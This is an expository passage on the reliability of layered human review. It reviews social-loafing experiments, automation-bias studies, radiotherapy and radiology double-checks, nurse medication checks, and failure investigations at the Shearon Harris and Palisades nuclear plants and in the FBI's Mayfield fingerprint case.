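Reviewers may work less carefully when they know that someone else will also read the work. Psychologists first tested this with tasks much simpler than inspection, and a few researchers have since used tasks closer to real checking.

### Social loafing and social compensation

In the 1880s, a researcher named Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. One person averaged 63 kg, but eight people together managed only 248 kg, less than four times as much. Poor coordination could explain part of the loss, since eight people do not all pull in exactly the same direction at the same moment.

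*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) separated the effects of coordination and effort in an experiment that asked students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they could not tell who else was shouting. On some trials a student shouted alone but believed others were joining in. With one imagined partner, students shouted at 82% of the intensity they reached when they knew they were alone, and with five imagined partners at 74%. Poor coordination cannot explain this drop, because nobody else was shouting. Latane and colleagues called the reduction in effort social loafing.

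They suggested that people loaf partly because nobody can tell from a group's total how much each member contributed, and they tested this idea in 1981. Students who believed the experimenters could always measure their individual shouting tried equally hard alone and in groups. Those who believed nobody could ever identify their contribution made a consistently low effort, even when they shouted alone.

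Loafing can affect attention as well as physical effort. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on how people use automated aids, cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

People sometimes work harder in a group than alone. In 1991 Kipling Williams and Steven Karau asked students to think up ideas, either for a joint total or for individual scores. Students who expected their partner to do badly produced more for the joint total than for their own score, as long as the task seemed meaningful. This effect, called social compensation, implies that a reviewer's effort depends partly on what the reviewer thinks of the analyst.

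In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which Bertović summarises, students looked for 12 errors in transcripts. Those who believed that another person or a computer was also checking made more errors than those working alone, especially if they thought the other checker was reliable. They loafed less when the researchers could identify each student's work.

### Two experiments with ultrasonic data

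Bertović tested whether people who inspect materials would loaf too. Participants examined 20 ultrasonic images of parts for copper canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. They had to find and measure 37 indications, which are signals strong enough to report.

In the first experiment, 29 people did the task twice. Bertović told them once that they were working alone and once that a partner would do the same task after them. She expected them to do worse when told about a partner, but found no significant difference. On average they missed one indication in each condition. They measured five indications wrongly when working alone and six when they expected a partner.

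Bertović suggests several reasons for the result. The participants may have welcomed the task as a chance to learn, and they knew it concerned the safe disposal of nuclear waste. They may also have assumed the partner was a classmate or colleague, whom they would not want to let down. Since the same people did the task under both instructions, they may have approached it the same way each time.

The design also made loafing hard to detect. The task was easy enough that people found 36 of 37 indications, and someone who tried slightly less hard might still have found nearly all of them. Participants were anonymous in both conditions. In the 1981 shouting experiment, students whose contributions nobody could identify made as little effort alone as in groups, so anonymity may have removed the difference Bertović was looking for.

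She kept the results anonymous because experienced inspectors in an earlier study had spent hours on an area they would normally inspect much faster, afraid of what their superiors would think. They returned to their usual pace once the researchers promised them anonymity.

In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report they believed another inspector had written. It contained 13 errors: three missed indications, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Bertović told some participants that the inspector was very experienced and gave the others no information. She expected the informed checkers to trust the report more and catch fewer errors, but the two groups performed about equally well.

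The report was probably too poor for the test to work. Bertović had meant to include nine errors and discovered the other four only afterwards. Anyone who checked the report could see that the inspector had done poorly, whatever they had been told about experience. Only five participants rated the inspector's performance above their own. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a checker has to find the one error in a respected colleague's otherwise good work.

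Bertović then compared all 55 checkers' results with the report they had received. The checkers had found more of the indications, measured a larger share of them correctly and left fewer false alarms. She interprets this as social compensation for a weak partner. But the report contained a fixed set of errors, so a checker could improve on it with ordinary effort by correcting a few and adding none. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the checkers tried harder than usual.

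On average, the checkers' results contained as many wrong measurements as the original report. People in the first experiment, who measured every indication themselves, got only five or six wrong. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people, but it suggests that some checkers accepted the measurements they were given.

Three-quarters of the participants in the two experiments were trainees, and the rest were researchers or trainers. None had experience evaluating this kind of data, and each session lasted at most about two hours. Inspectors who have worked with the same colleagues for years may trust them much more. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors said they were unlikely to find an indication that another inspector had missed. People who believe this have little reason to search hard when they inspect after someone else.

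### Crews and accountability

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can notice what the other misses. Skitka tested this arrangement on a simple flight simulator, comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events such as a gauge entering its danger zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

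On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If both members of a pair had watched independently and as alertly as a person working alone, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events (6 × 0.31²). The experiment had 48 crews of each kind, which was probably enough to detect an improvement that large.

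The co-pilots may have been loafing, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and may have been too busy to watch the gauges. The experiment is therefore a poor test of loafing, though its setup is fairly realistic because a second checker often has other work to do.

A 2013 experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel provides clearer evidence of loafing, because the partner was imaginary and could not help or distract anyone. According to Bertović, people monitoring an automated system checked it less often when they believed a partner shared the job, which made them more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when they expected the researchers to record their individual performance and give them feedback. An earlier study by Marold found that people monitored more carefully if they heard that their partner might not be trying.

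Making people accountable has had mixed results in other experiments. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, which had no significant effect. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

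*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that accountability did help in a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, which may be why additional accountability changed their behaviour less. An organisation whose reviewers already sign their work may also gain little from reminding them that they are responsible.

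### Which measures have the best evidence

Seeding rare targets has the strongest experimental support. Airport X-ray machines can insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags and immediately show screeners whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare, which counteracts the low-prevalence effect. In Jeremy Wolfe's earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped volunteers, and in 2013 his group found that newly trained airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. These results come from controlled tests, so they show less about how much seeding improves detection at a working checkpoint. Seeding helps mainly by lowering the threshold for reporting a target, so an organisation should also expect more false alarms.

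Individual feedback comes next. The experiments on loafing support it fairly consistently, although most of them used students. The pilots' results suggest that accountability without feedback may not be enough. Seeding can supply this feedback by giving each reviewer a catch rate for the seeded targets.

Reasonable evidence also supports blind second readings. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had identified as a match years earlier, but told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one examiner still called the pair a match, while three excluded it and one called it inconclusive.

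Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, and knowing a colleague's conclusion does not always cause errors. In a 2009 experiment by Glenn Langenburg and colleagues, examiners who received biasing information reached fewer definite conclusions than a control group but also made fewer errors. In a Dutch breast screening study published in 2015, blind second readings detected a larger share of cancers than second readings in which the reader could see the first result, but they also led to more referrals for further tests.

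The evidence for checklists is promising but comes from smaller tests. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) asked eight hospital physicists to review software-generated treatment plans for cancer patients. Each physicist reviewed ten plans, five with a planted error, and together they found 27 of the 40 errors. Two weeks later they reviewed ten similar plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40. The improvement was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from practice, because everyone used the checklist second.

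Most of the physicists found the checklist too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainee physicists, randomly assigned to work with or without it. Trainees with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors (70%), compared with 21 of 40 (53%) for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups may not have been equivalent because some people in the checklist group dropped out. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because 21 errors among eight people is an average of 2.6, but the paper gives 2.9.

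Checklists seem to help most with errors that reviewers would not otherwise think to look for. With the checklist, the physicists found 75% of the errors in which the dose was scaled too high or too low, compared with 25% without it. However, a checklist cannot replace knowledge. Only one of the six trainees with the checklist, and none of those without it, noticed an error that left part of the target area without the intended radiation dose.

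The tests probably overstate how much the checklist helps reviewers catch errors in general. Nealon and colleagues used the same analysis of likely failures to write the checklist and to choose the planted errors, so the list directed reviewers towards the kinds of error in the test. They did not test whether reviewers with a list become worse at noticing problems not on it. They also give no false-alarm rate for the sound plans, so some of the gain could come from reviewers being more willing to report errors.

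Only one experiment supports training people about specific errors. Skitka explained to some crews how people come to rely too much on automated aids. These crews followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. It may be easier to teach people to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

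Breaks helped Mackworth's volunteers, but people who set their own pace may need them less. In 2024 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 readers who had examined mammograms from more than a million women. The readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, and the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. They could pause when they wished, so the study does not show that forbidding breaks would be safe.

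Evidence for preventing interruptions is weaker. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 nurses in two Australian hospitals give patients medicine, and reported in 2010 that the risk of a clinical error rose by about 13% with each interruption. But difficult patients may cause both interruptions and errors. In a 2017 experiment, Lauren Williams and Trafton Drew interrupted people who were searching chest scans for signs of cancer. The searches took longer but were about as accurate. Eye tracking suggested that people forgot which areas they had already searched. In a busy workplace, people might not go back over those areas, so interruptions could still cause misses.

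Simply telling people to check has the least support. Some of Skitka's crews were told in training that they must verify every instruction from the automated aid, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors.

Rules that require a second person to check can fail in the same way. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) describes a training exercise at a Swiss hospital whose geriatric department requires an independent double-check for every opioid dose. In a simulated medication room, 86 pairs of staff prepared morphine for a dummy patient while two assessors watched for seven parts of a proper double-check, such as confirming the patient's identity and going back to the original prescription. The median pair did one of the seven. Pairs checked the dose more often than any other item, but only 48% did so. 9%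 checked whether to give the medicine by mouth or under the skin.

The staff knew it was an exercise, so they may have behaved differently than they would on a ward. Some may not have known how to do the check properly, since only 22% rated their knowledge of the safety rules as high before the session. Afterwards 79% did, but Hannou and colleagues had no control group and did not test whether the training improved later checks.

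## What hospital records show about layered checks

Hospitals keep some of the best records of review layers working in sequence. Many radiotherapy departments ask staff to report errors even when they harm no one, and the reports often show where an error began and which check found it. Researchers have also compared pairs of readings of the same medical scan and watched pairs of nurses check medicines on the ward. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary work, where nobody knows the total number of errors.

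### Checks that could have caught an error

In radiotherapy, a doctor outlines the tumour on a CT scan and prescribes a dose, a planner designs the beams to deliver it, and therapists run the treatment machine. Other staff check the work between these steps. The most widely quoted figures for such checks come from *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, 2012). Staff at two US university clinics had reported 4,407 incidents, none of which harmed a patient. Ford and colleagues selected the 292 that could have been most serious and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one.

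A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63% of these incidents, while each of the other checks could have detected less than half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise the figure. Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020), in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*, quote 67% for the physicist's review, but the original figure is 63%.

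The 97% is the share of incidents that at least one of the seven checks could have detected. According to Medical Xpress (2011), an early version of the study used the same approach and found that about six checks could have prevented more than 90% of the incidents. Since Ford and colleagues considered each incident separately, they did not have to assume that the checks fail independently. But they assumed that each check finds every error it could detect, so 97% is an upper limit on what the seven checks would catch in practice.

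People who quote the study often miss this distinction. Cancer Care Ontario (2020) gives the physicist's review a "detection rate" of more than 60%. HealthLeaders reported that five checks, if clinics used them consistently, would have prevented 97% of 4,000 errors and near misses. The 97% figure applies only to the 292 serious incidents, and even a check that is used consistently will not prevent an error the checker overlooks.

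The study is more useful for choosing checks than for predicting missed errors. On average, four of the 15 checks could have detected each serious incident. Some common checks, including the tests that many clinics run on complex beams before treatment, added little when combined with the others. About nine of the 292 serious incidents could not have been detected by any of the standard checks.

### What the physicists caught

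Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, measured how many of the detectable errors physicists caught. Three years of reports from one institution included 356 potentially serious near misses that began before the physicist's review. The review could have detected 180 of them. Of these, 55 never reached the review, presumably because someone had already found them. The physicists caught 47 of the other 125, or 38%.

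The catch rate is even lower if it includes errors that the review could not have detected. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review* (2015), an earlier analysis that probably used some of the same reports, covers 139 near misses that staff found at the review or later. Physicists could have detected 73 of these at the review but caught 31, which is 42% of the detectable errors and 22% of all the recorded errors that reached the review.

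Suppose each of Ford and colleagues' checks finds only 38% of the errors it could detect. An error that four checks could detect would then escape all four 15% of the time if the checks fail independently (0.62⁴), and 33% of the time if their dependence is high on THERP's scale. An error that only one check could detect would escape 62% of the time. Ford and colleagues count both kinds of error as detectable.

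Physicists did better in a test by Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018). *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness* describes how they planted errors in six mock treatment charts and asked eight physicists to review them as they normally would. The physicists caught 67% of the errors, which may be where the misquoted figure comes from. Their success depended heavily on the type of error. They noticed a wrong centre point for the beams 93% of the time when it was in a reference image, but only 38% of the time when it was in the planning system. None of them noticed that a planner had used the wrong CT scan.

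Errors were much more common in the mock charts, which each contained several, than in ordinary work, and this may explain part of the difference between 67% and 38%. Reporting habits could also explain much of it. Suppose 200 detectable errors reach a reviewer, who catches 140 (70%). If the reviewer fixes most of these on the spot and reports only 35, while colleagues later find and report all 60 of the others, the catch rate calculated from the log will be 37% (35 out of 95). The log can also overstate the catch rate. If the reviewer reports all 140 but colleagues find and report only 20 of the other 60, the calculated rate will be 88% (140 out of 160).

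In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) studied a log from a New York radiotherapy department that held too few reports of some errors and too many of others. Staff there meet daily to review prescriptions and tumour outlines before anyone plans the treatment. The department had previously found that 28% of cases needed some change at this stage. Yet fewer than 15 of the nearly 1,600 reports were about inaccurate outlines, probably because staff corrected them at the meeting and did not think of them as incidents. In contrast, staff filed 166 reports about patients who had no completed pregnancy form, though they had caught 164 of these omissions by the time of the planning scan.

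The physicists' results at this department also varied with the type of error. Their final check of the plan caught 14 of 16 errors about which side of the body to treat, but only 10 of 32 errors in the beam settings. An earlier review by a physicist caught 7 of 22 plans that were not good enough. Therapists, who do their own check just before treatment, caught many of the errors the physicists had missed. A log like this one can therefore show that a later layer is useful, even if it cannot give a reliable catch rate for either layer.

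If an earlier layer improves, later layers should find fewer errors. At the Cleveland Clinic, Xia and colleagues introduced software that checks plans for common faults, in addition to standard documents and checklists. The therapists' check found planning errors in 3.4% of plans before the software was introduced and 1.5% afterwards. The rate of more serious errors fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. However, the total error rate was already falling before the software was introduced, and it rose from 0.8% to 1.9% between 2016 and 2017, so the software may not explain the whole decline. The rate would also fall if therapists reported errors less often.

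Some errors are hard to catch because the chart is consistent but wrong. *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021) debates how much of the physicists' work software should take over. Chen gives the example of a patient who has had radiotherapy before but whose chart has no tick in the relevant box. Software that reads only the chart would treat this person as a new patient, whereas a physicist might know about the earlier treatment from a meeting or an email. *Quality assurance in radiotherapy* covers ten years at one centre, where 42% of the 624 reported incidents involved documentation, mostly because someone had transferred data wrongly or communicated badly.

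### Second readings of medical scans

Radiologists disagree about whether a colleague should routinely read the same scan again. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) examined 46 studies of this practice, excluding screening programmes and the checking of trainees' work. The rate of significant discrepancies between the two readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate was for emergency head scans, and the highest was for patients referred from other hospitals to a children's hospital, who probably had more complicated conditions.

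A discrepancy rate leaves out the errors that both readers made, so it is not a catch rate. In one study with a discrepancy rate of 2%, all the radiologists worked at the same institution. They may have been very accurate, or they may have tended to miss the same things.

Many of the studies also treat the second reader as correct by definition, which is a reasonable approximation when the second reader is a specialist. In the children's hospital study, the specialist's reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases where doctors later established the diagnosis. In a similar study of brain and spine scans, the figure was 84%. But second readers make mistakes too. In a study of whole-body scans of injured patients, the second reader found injuries that the first had missed in 85 of 177 patients, but missed injuries in 14.

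Some of the studies compared readings with a separate standard, such as a camera examination of the bowel, so they can show how often two readers missed the same abnormality. The table gives the share of abnormalities that readers detected in five of these studies. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Images | One reader | Two readers | Two readers if independent | Share of the first reader's misses that the second found |
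|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% | 55% |
| X-rays of the bowel | 68% | 82% | 90% | 44% |
| Chest CT, nodules (2005, Germany) | 64% | 79% | 87% | 42% |
| Chest CT, nodules (2005, US) | 50% | 63% | 75% | 26% |
| Chest X-rays, lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 55% | 19% |

In every study, two readers together found fewer abnormalities than they would have if their misses were independent. All five results fall between moderate and high dependence on THERP's scale. The readers worked separately in at least four of the studies, so hard cases must account for most of the overlap in their misses, as in the spreadsheet tests. The breast study covered 1,541 cases, but the others covered only 9 to 100 patients or images each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

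Adding a second reader also increased false alarms. Specificity fell from 88% to 81% for breast MRI, from 96% to 91% for the bowel X-rays and from 92% to 87% for the chest X-rays. The chest X-ray study tested pairs who read the images together and agreed on an answer. Their specificity matched a single reader's, but they found only 37% of the cancers, compared with 46% for pairs who worked separately and 33% for one reader.

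Blind arbitration gave better results in a 1978 study in which eight radiologists each read 100 chest X-rays. When two of them disagreed, the researchers used the reading of a third, who had not seen the first two readings. This reduced errors by 37% but added 19% to the cost of each correct reading.

In practice, the second radiologist usually sees the first report before it becomes final. Geijer and Geijer found only two studies that came close to this arrangement. In one, the readers disagreed on 30% of scans of injured patients, but the second reading changed care for 2.3% of the patients. In the other, the readers disagreed in major ways on 17% of scans of cancer patients, and treatment changed for 3%. An earlier meta-analysis of CT scans, which Geijer and Geijer cite, found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases overall and in fewer when the second reader had seen the first report. The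 rate may have been lower because readers who see a report tend to accept it, but the studies may also have differed in other ways.

Norwegian radiologists read about a third of all studies twice, and by one estimate the second readings took 20 to 25% of their departments' working hours. Geijer and Geijer suggest restricting second readings to high-risk types of examination, or sending scans to a specialist in the first place. A specialist might avoid some errors that a second reader would otherwise have to correct, but would still miss some abnormalities.

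### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is prompted, or "primed" in the research literature, if the first nurse announces the drug or the dose. An independent check gives the second nurse a chance to read an unclear prescription differently, whereas a prompted one encourages the second nurse to see what the first nurse described. Both nurses sign in either case, so the signatures don't show which kind of check took place.

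In an Australian trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, three wards for older patients gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Two of the wards switched between single and double checks, and the third always used double checks. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The second nurse prevented about 29% of the recorded errors, or one error for every 1,160 doses. Kruse's team doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018).

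The trial probably missed most errors. Its researchers relied on patients' charts and, for some kinds of error, on voluntary reports. Alain Koyama and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, say that studies typically find errors in 20 to 25% of doses, about a hundred times the trial's rate. Differences in the medicines and in what counts as an error are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Errors also became less common on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew that researchers were studying them.

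Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good. The first was an observational study of 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. The second was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a dummy patient. When hospital policy required a double-check, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose and all of them noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when it did not. The difference for the wrong dose was not statistically significant. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin than with a sedative, whatever the policy. The third study measured only whether nurses did the checks.

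The review found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, cites it as showing that double-checking, as nurses do it, is not effective. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but selectively. ISMP has a point, because most of the 13 studies did not distinguish independent checks from prompted ones. In the simulation, nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently. But a lack of good studies does not show that independent checks work on a busy ward, or that nurses have time to do them.

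Johanna Westbrook, one of Koyama's co-authors, led a much larger observational study at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked later compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their review of such studies, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, that nurses did an independent check for 1% of these doses and a prompted one for 92.5%. The other 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

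Where policy required a double-check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with the check and 71 without it. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the result was compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, so the comparison could not rule out a modest benefit, though it suggests that prompted checks prevent few errors. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work better.

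Double-checks appeared more useful when nurses chose to do them. For 1,577 doses, policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they asked for one on about a quarter. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. This may be because nurses ask for help when they are unsure, so the second nurse has a real question to answer. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, which could itself have reduced errors. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

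### Unreported errors and unperformed checks

The way researchers find errors can make checking look more effective than it is. In a trial of insulin injections that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses who used double-checks reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched patient records for errors by nurses who used single checks. People report only a fraction of their errors, so the double-checked group would probably have looked better even if the second check had no effect.

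A hospital may report more errors because it is more dangerous or because it is more honest about them. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies about who checks medicines during preparation and how often errors occur. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything. There is no obvious reason why double-checking only the most dangerous drugs would be worse than double-checking none. Units that have thought about which drugs are dangerous may be better at noticing and reporting errors.

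Some errors enter hospital records because someone outside the formal layers of review noticed them. In *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of recorded hospital errors, patients and families helped detect about one in ten of the medication errors. Patients who are unconscious, very young or unfamiliar with their medicines cannot provide this check, so more errors in their care may go unrecorded.

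Records of the checks can be just as misleading because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a documented double-check may not have been independent or careful. Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps in giving a medicine at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Dose calculation is one of the steps where an independent second attempt should help most. A record of only whether a double-check took place would not show that gap.

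Zhao and colleagues found that nurses commonly skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also skipped checks when they thought a medicine was safe or knew the patient well, and some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. Training, reminders and barcode systems improved adherence in some hospitals, but the evaluations were limited. Measures that get more nurses to record the check as complete do not necessarily make it independent.

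Nurses hold mixed views of double-checking. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 Swiss cancer nurses, and 94% were convinced that double-checking, as their unit did it, was beneficial. Yet 28% said it was often a superficial routine, and 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. Only 15% admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the other person, while 30% said that some colleagues did. Managers can use such surveys to find a weak layer that looks complete in the records.

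People can catch errors even when they skip steps of a check. In the Swiss simulation where the typical pair did one of seven parts of a double-check, Hannou and colleagues found that participants still spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards. While 95% drew up the correct volume, only 55% noticed a documented allergy. To find out whether a second check adds anything, a hospital could have the second nurse enter the dose before seeing the first nurse's answer. The record would then show every disagreement, including those that the two nurses now settle in conversation.

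## Investigations of errors that passed review

Operating records can show that a review layer let an error through, but they seldom show why. To find out, investigators interview the people involved and re-examine what those people saw.

### Shearon Harris

The lid of a pressurised water reactor has dozens of tubes, called nozzles, welded through it. The metal can crack under stress in hot reactor water, so contractors scan the nozzles with ultrasound and analysts read the recordings. During a refuelling shutdown at Shearon Harris in spring 2012, analysts from the contractor AREVA found flaws in four nozzles, which the operator repaired, but they missed a flaw in a fifth. In May 2013, the operator asked EPRI to re-read the recordings before the next shutdown, and EPRI found the 0.26-inch flaw. The plant shut down two days later. The crack went about a quarter of the way through the tube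 wall and had not leaked.

NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), a special inspection report, states that at least two qualified analysts had read all the data. Plant staff then checked that the datasheets were complete and accurate and that the scans covered the right areas. They did not judge the signals, so only the second analyst could have caught the flaw after the first missed it.

It is unclear how independent the second reading was. Sanquist and Harrison state that there was no independent review, but the NRC was less definite. Neither the contract nor the engineering code required the analysts to reach separate conclusions before comparing notes. The two analysts sat close together and gave inconsistent accounts of whether they had worked independently, but the plant's investigators found no hard evidence that they had not.

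The plant's investigators thought that time pressure or inadequate oversight was the likely cause and that working conditions may have contributed. The workspace was cramped and noisy. One analyst had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17. Shared fatigue could make two analysts miss the same flaw even if they never spoke to each other. But the analysts said these conditions were typical of other plants, and they had found four flawed nozzles under them. The investigators would have needed to compare tired analysts with rested ones to tell how much fatigue mattered.

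Accounts also differ on how hard the flaw was to see. Seven senior examiners told NRC that it was visible in the recording and a qualified analyst should have found it. According to Sanquist and Harrison, the plant described it as challenging to detect in its own analysis. The examiners already knew there was a flaw, which may have made it look more obvious. EPRI's finding is better evidence that it was visible, because nobody had told EPRI that the analysts had missed anything.

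When the plant inspected the lid again in 2013, four teams analysed the data in separate rooms, using several procedures. The NRC nevertheless decided that the lack of a general requirement for independent review was not a wider safety concern, because analysts had found the vast majority of flaws under the existing rules. This argument is weak because missed flaws are not counted until somebody finds them.

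### Palisades

In November 2018, workers at the Palisades plant saw dried boric acid near one of the nozzles on the reactor lid. Reactor water contains boric acid, so the deposit suggested a leak. The contractor, Framatome (formerly AREVA), had just scanned this nozzle without reporting a flaw. NRC inspectors asked whether the scan had shown anything, according to the agency's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report* (2019). Framatome's staff looked at the data again and found a crack that went all the way through the tube wall. They then re-read the data for the other nozzles and found flaws in two more.

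*Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight inspections between 2007 and 2018 missed a crack that was present in the recordings, although NRC's inspectors counted seven. Each time, the analysts took the signal for a harmless distortion that welding had left in the tube. If each inspection had independently had a 30% chance of missing the crack, the chance of eight misses in a row would have been about 1 in 15,000. This calculation is rough because the crack was probably harder to see when it was smaller, but the readings were clearly far from independent.

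Framatome's analysts compared each new recording only with the one from the previous shutdown, about 18 months earlier. If a crack deepens by 5% of the wall thickness between inspections, and analysts notice only changes above 10%, they will never notice the growth this way, but a comparison with the recording from three inspections earlier would show a 15% change. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc.* (2019) confirms that something like this happened. A senior Framatome examiner showed the inspectors that the growth would have been obvious in a comparison with data from three shutdowns earlier.

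Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of report" for missing something because they trusted an earlier report too much. It accounted for 6% of the errors in the analysis of radiologists' mistakes that Sanquist and Harrison cite. But another 5% occurred because the radiologist had not consulted earlier scans or reports, so hiding the history from analysts would cause errors too. It may be better for analysts to interpret the new data first, and then compare it with several earlier recordings rather than with the last analyst's conclusion.

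Framatome called the root cause "misjudgement" and listed seven contributing causes. The tubes at Palisades were unusually thin and distorted, and the scans used six pairs of ultrasonic sensors instead of the usual two, which gave analysts much more data to interpret. The contractor's staff had not seen a crack that started on the inner surface of a nozzle since about 2002. Their training just before the inspection covered only cracks that start on the outer surface, because AREVA had missed that kind at Shearon Harris. This made them more likely to miss a crack that started on the inner surface.

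Framatome, the contractor, had learned from the Shearon Harris case which flaw to look for. The plant's owner, Entergy, had not formally reviewed the case for lessons and missed the more general one about independent review. Framatome's procedure required analysts to work independently, but Entergy admitted that its staff had not rigorously challenged whether they did.

Entergy also blamed an earlier decision to stop testing the nozzles with eddy currents. The NRC's inspectors did not accept this, because the ultrasonic method was qualified on its own to find cracks on the inner surface. But analysts can still misread a signal from a qualified method. Framatome used eddy currents in 2018 to settle doubts about some of the nozzles, and a second kind of signal might have led analysts to question their explanation years earlier.

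### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner searched for it in a database covering tens of millions of people, compared it with the closest candidates and concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed.

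*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that they did not think the prints matched, but the FBI laboratory did not re-examine its conclusion. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. An independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the match. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

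The FBI asked seven outside experts to explain why four experienced examiners had made the same mistake. The last three examiners had known what the first had concluded. The experts decided that this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations within the FBI, and they recommended blind verification.

The inspector general had more time and evidence than the panel and was more cautious. The chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, identifies possible problems with the independence of verification as a risk for future cases, but finds too little evidence that they caused this error. The evidence was limited partly because the verifier declined to be interviewed and FBI rules at the time did not require verifiers to write down their reasons.

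The evidence of bias was stronger in the first examination. The examiner had marked 15 features that the print on the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten of them also fitted Daoud's print, so the two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. The other five had no equivalent in Daoud's print, and none of them was among the seven features the examiner had marked before the database search. The inspector general concluded that the examiner had seen features in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into the blurred one.

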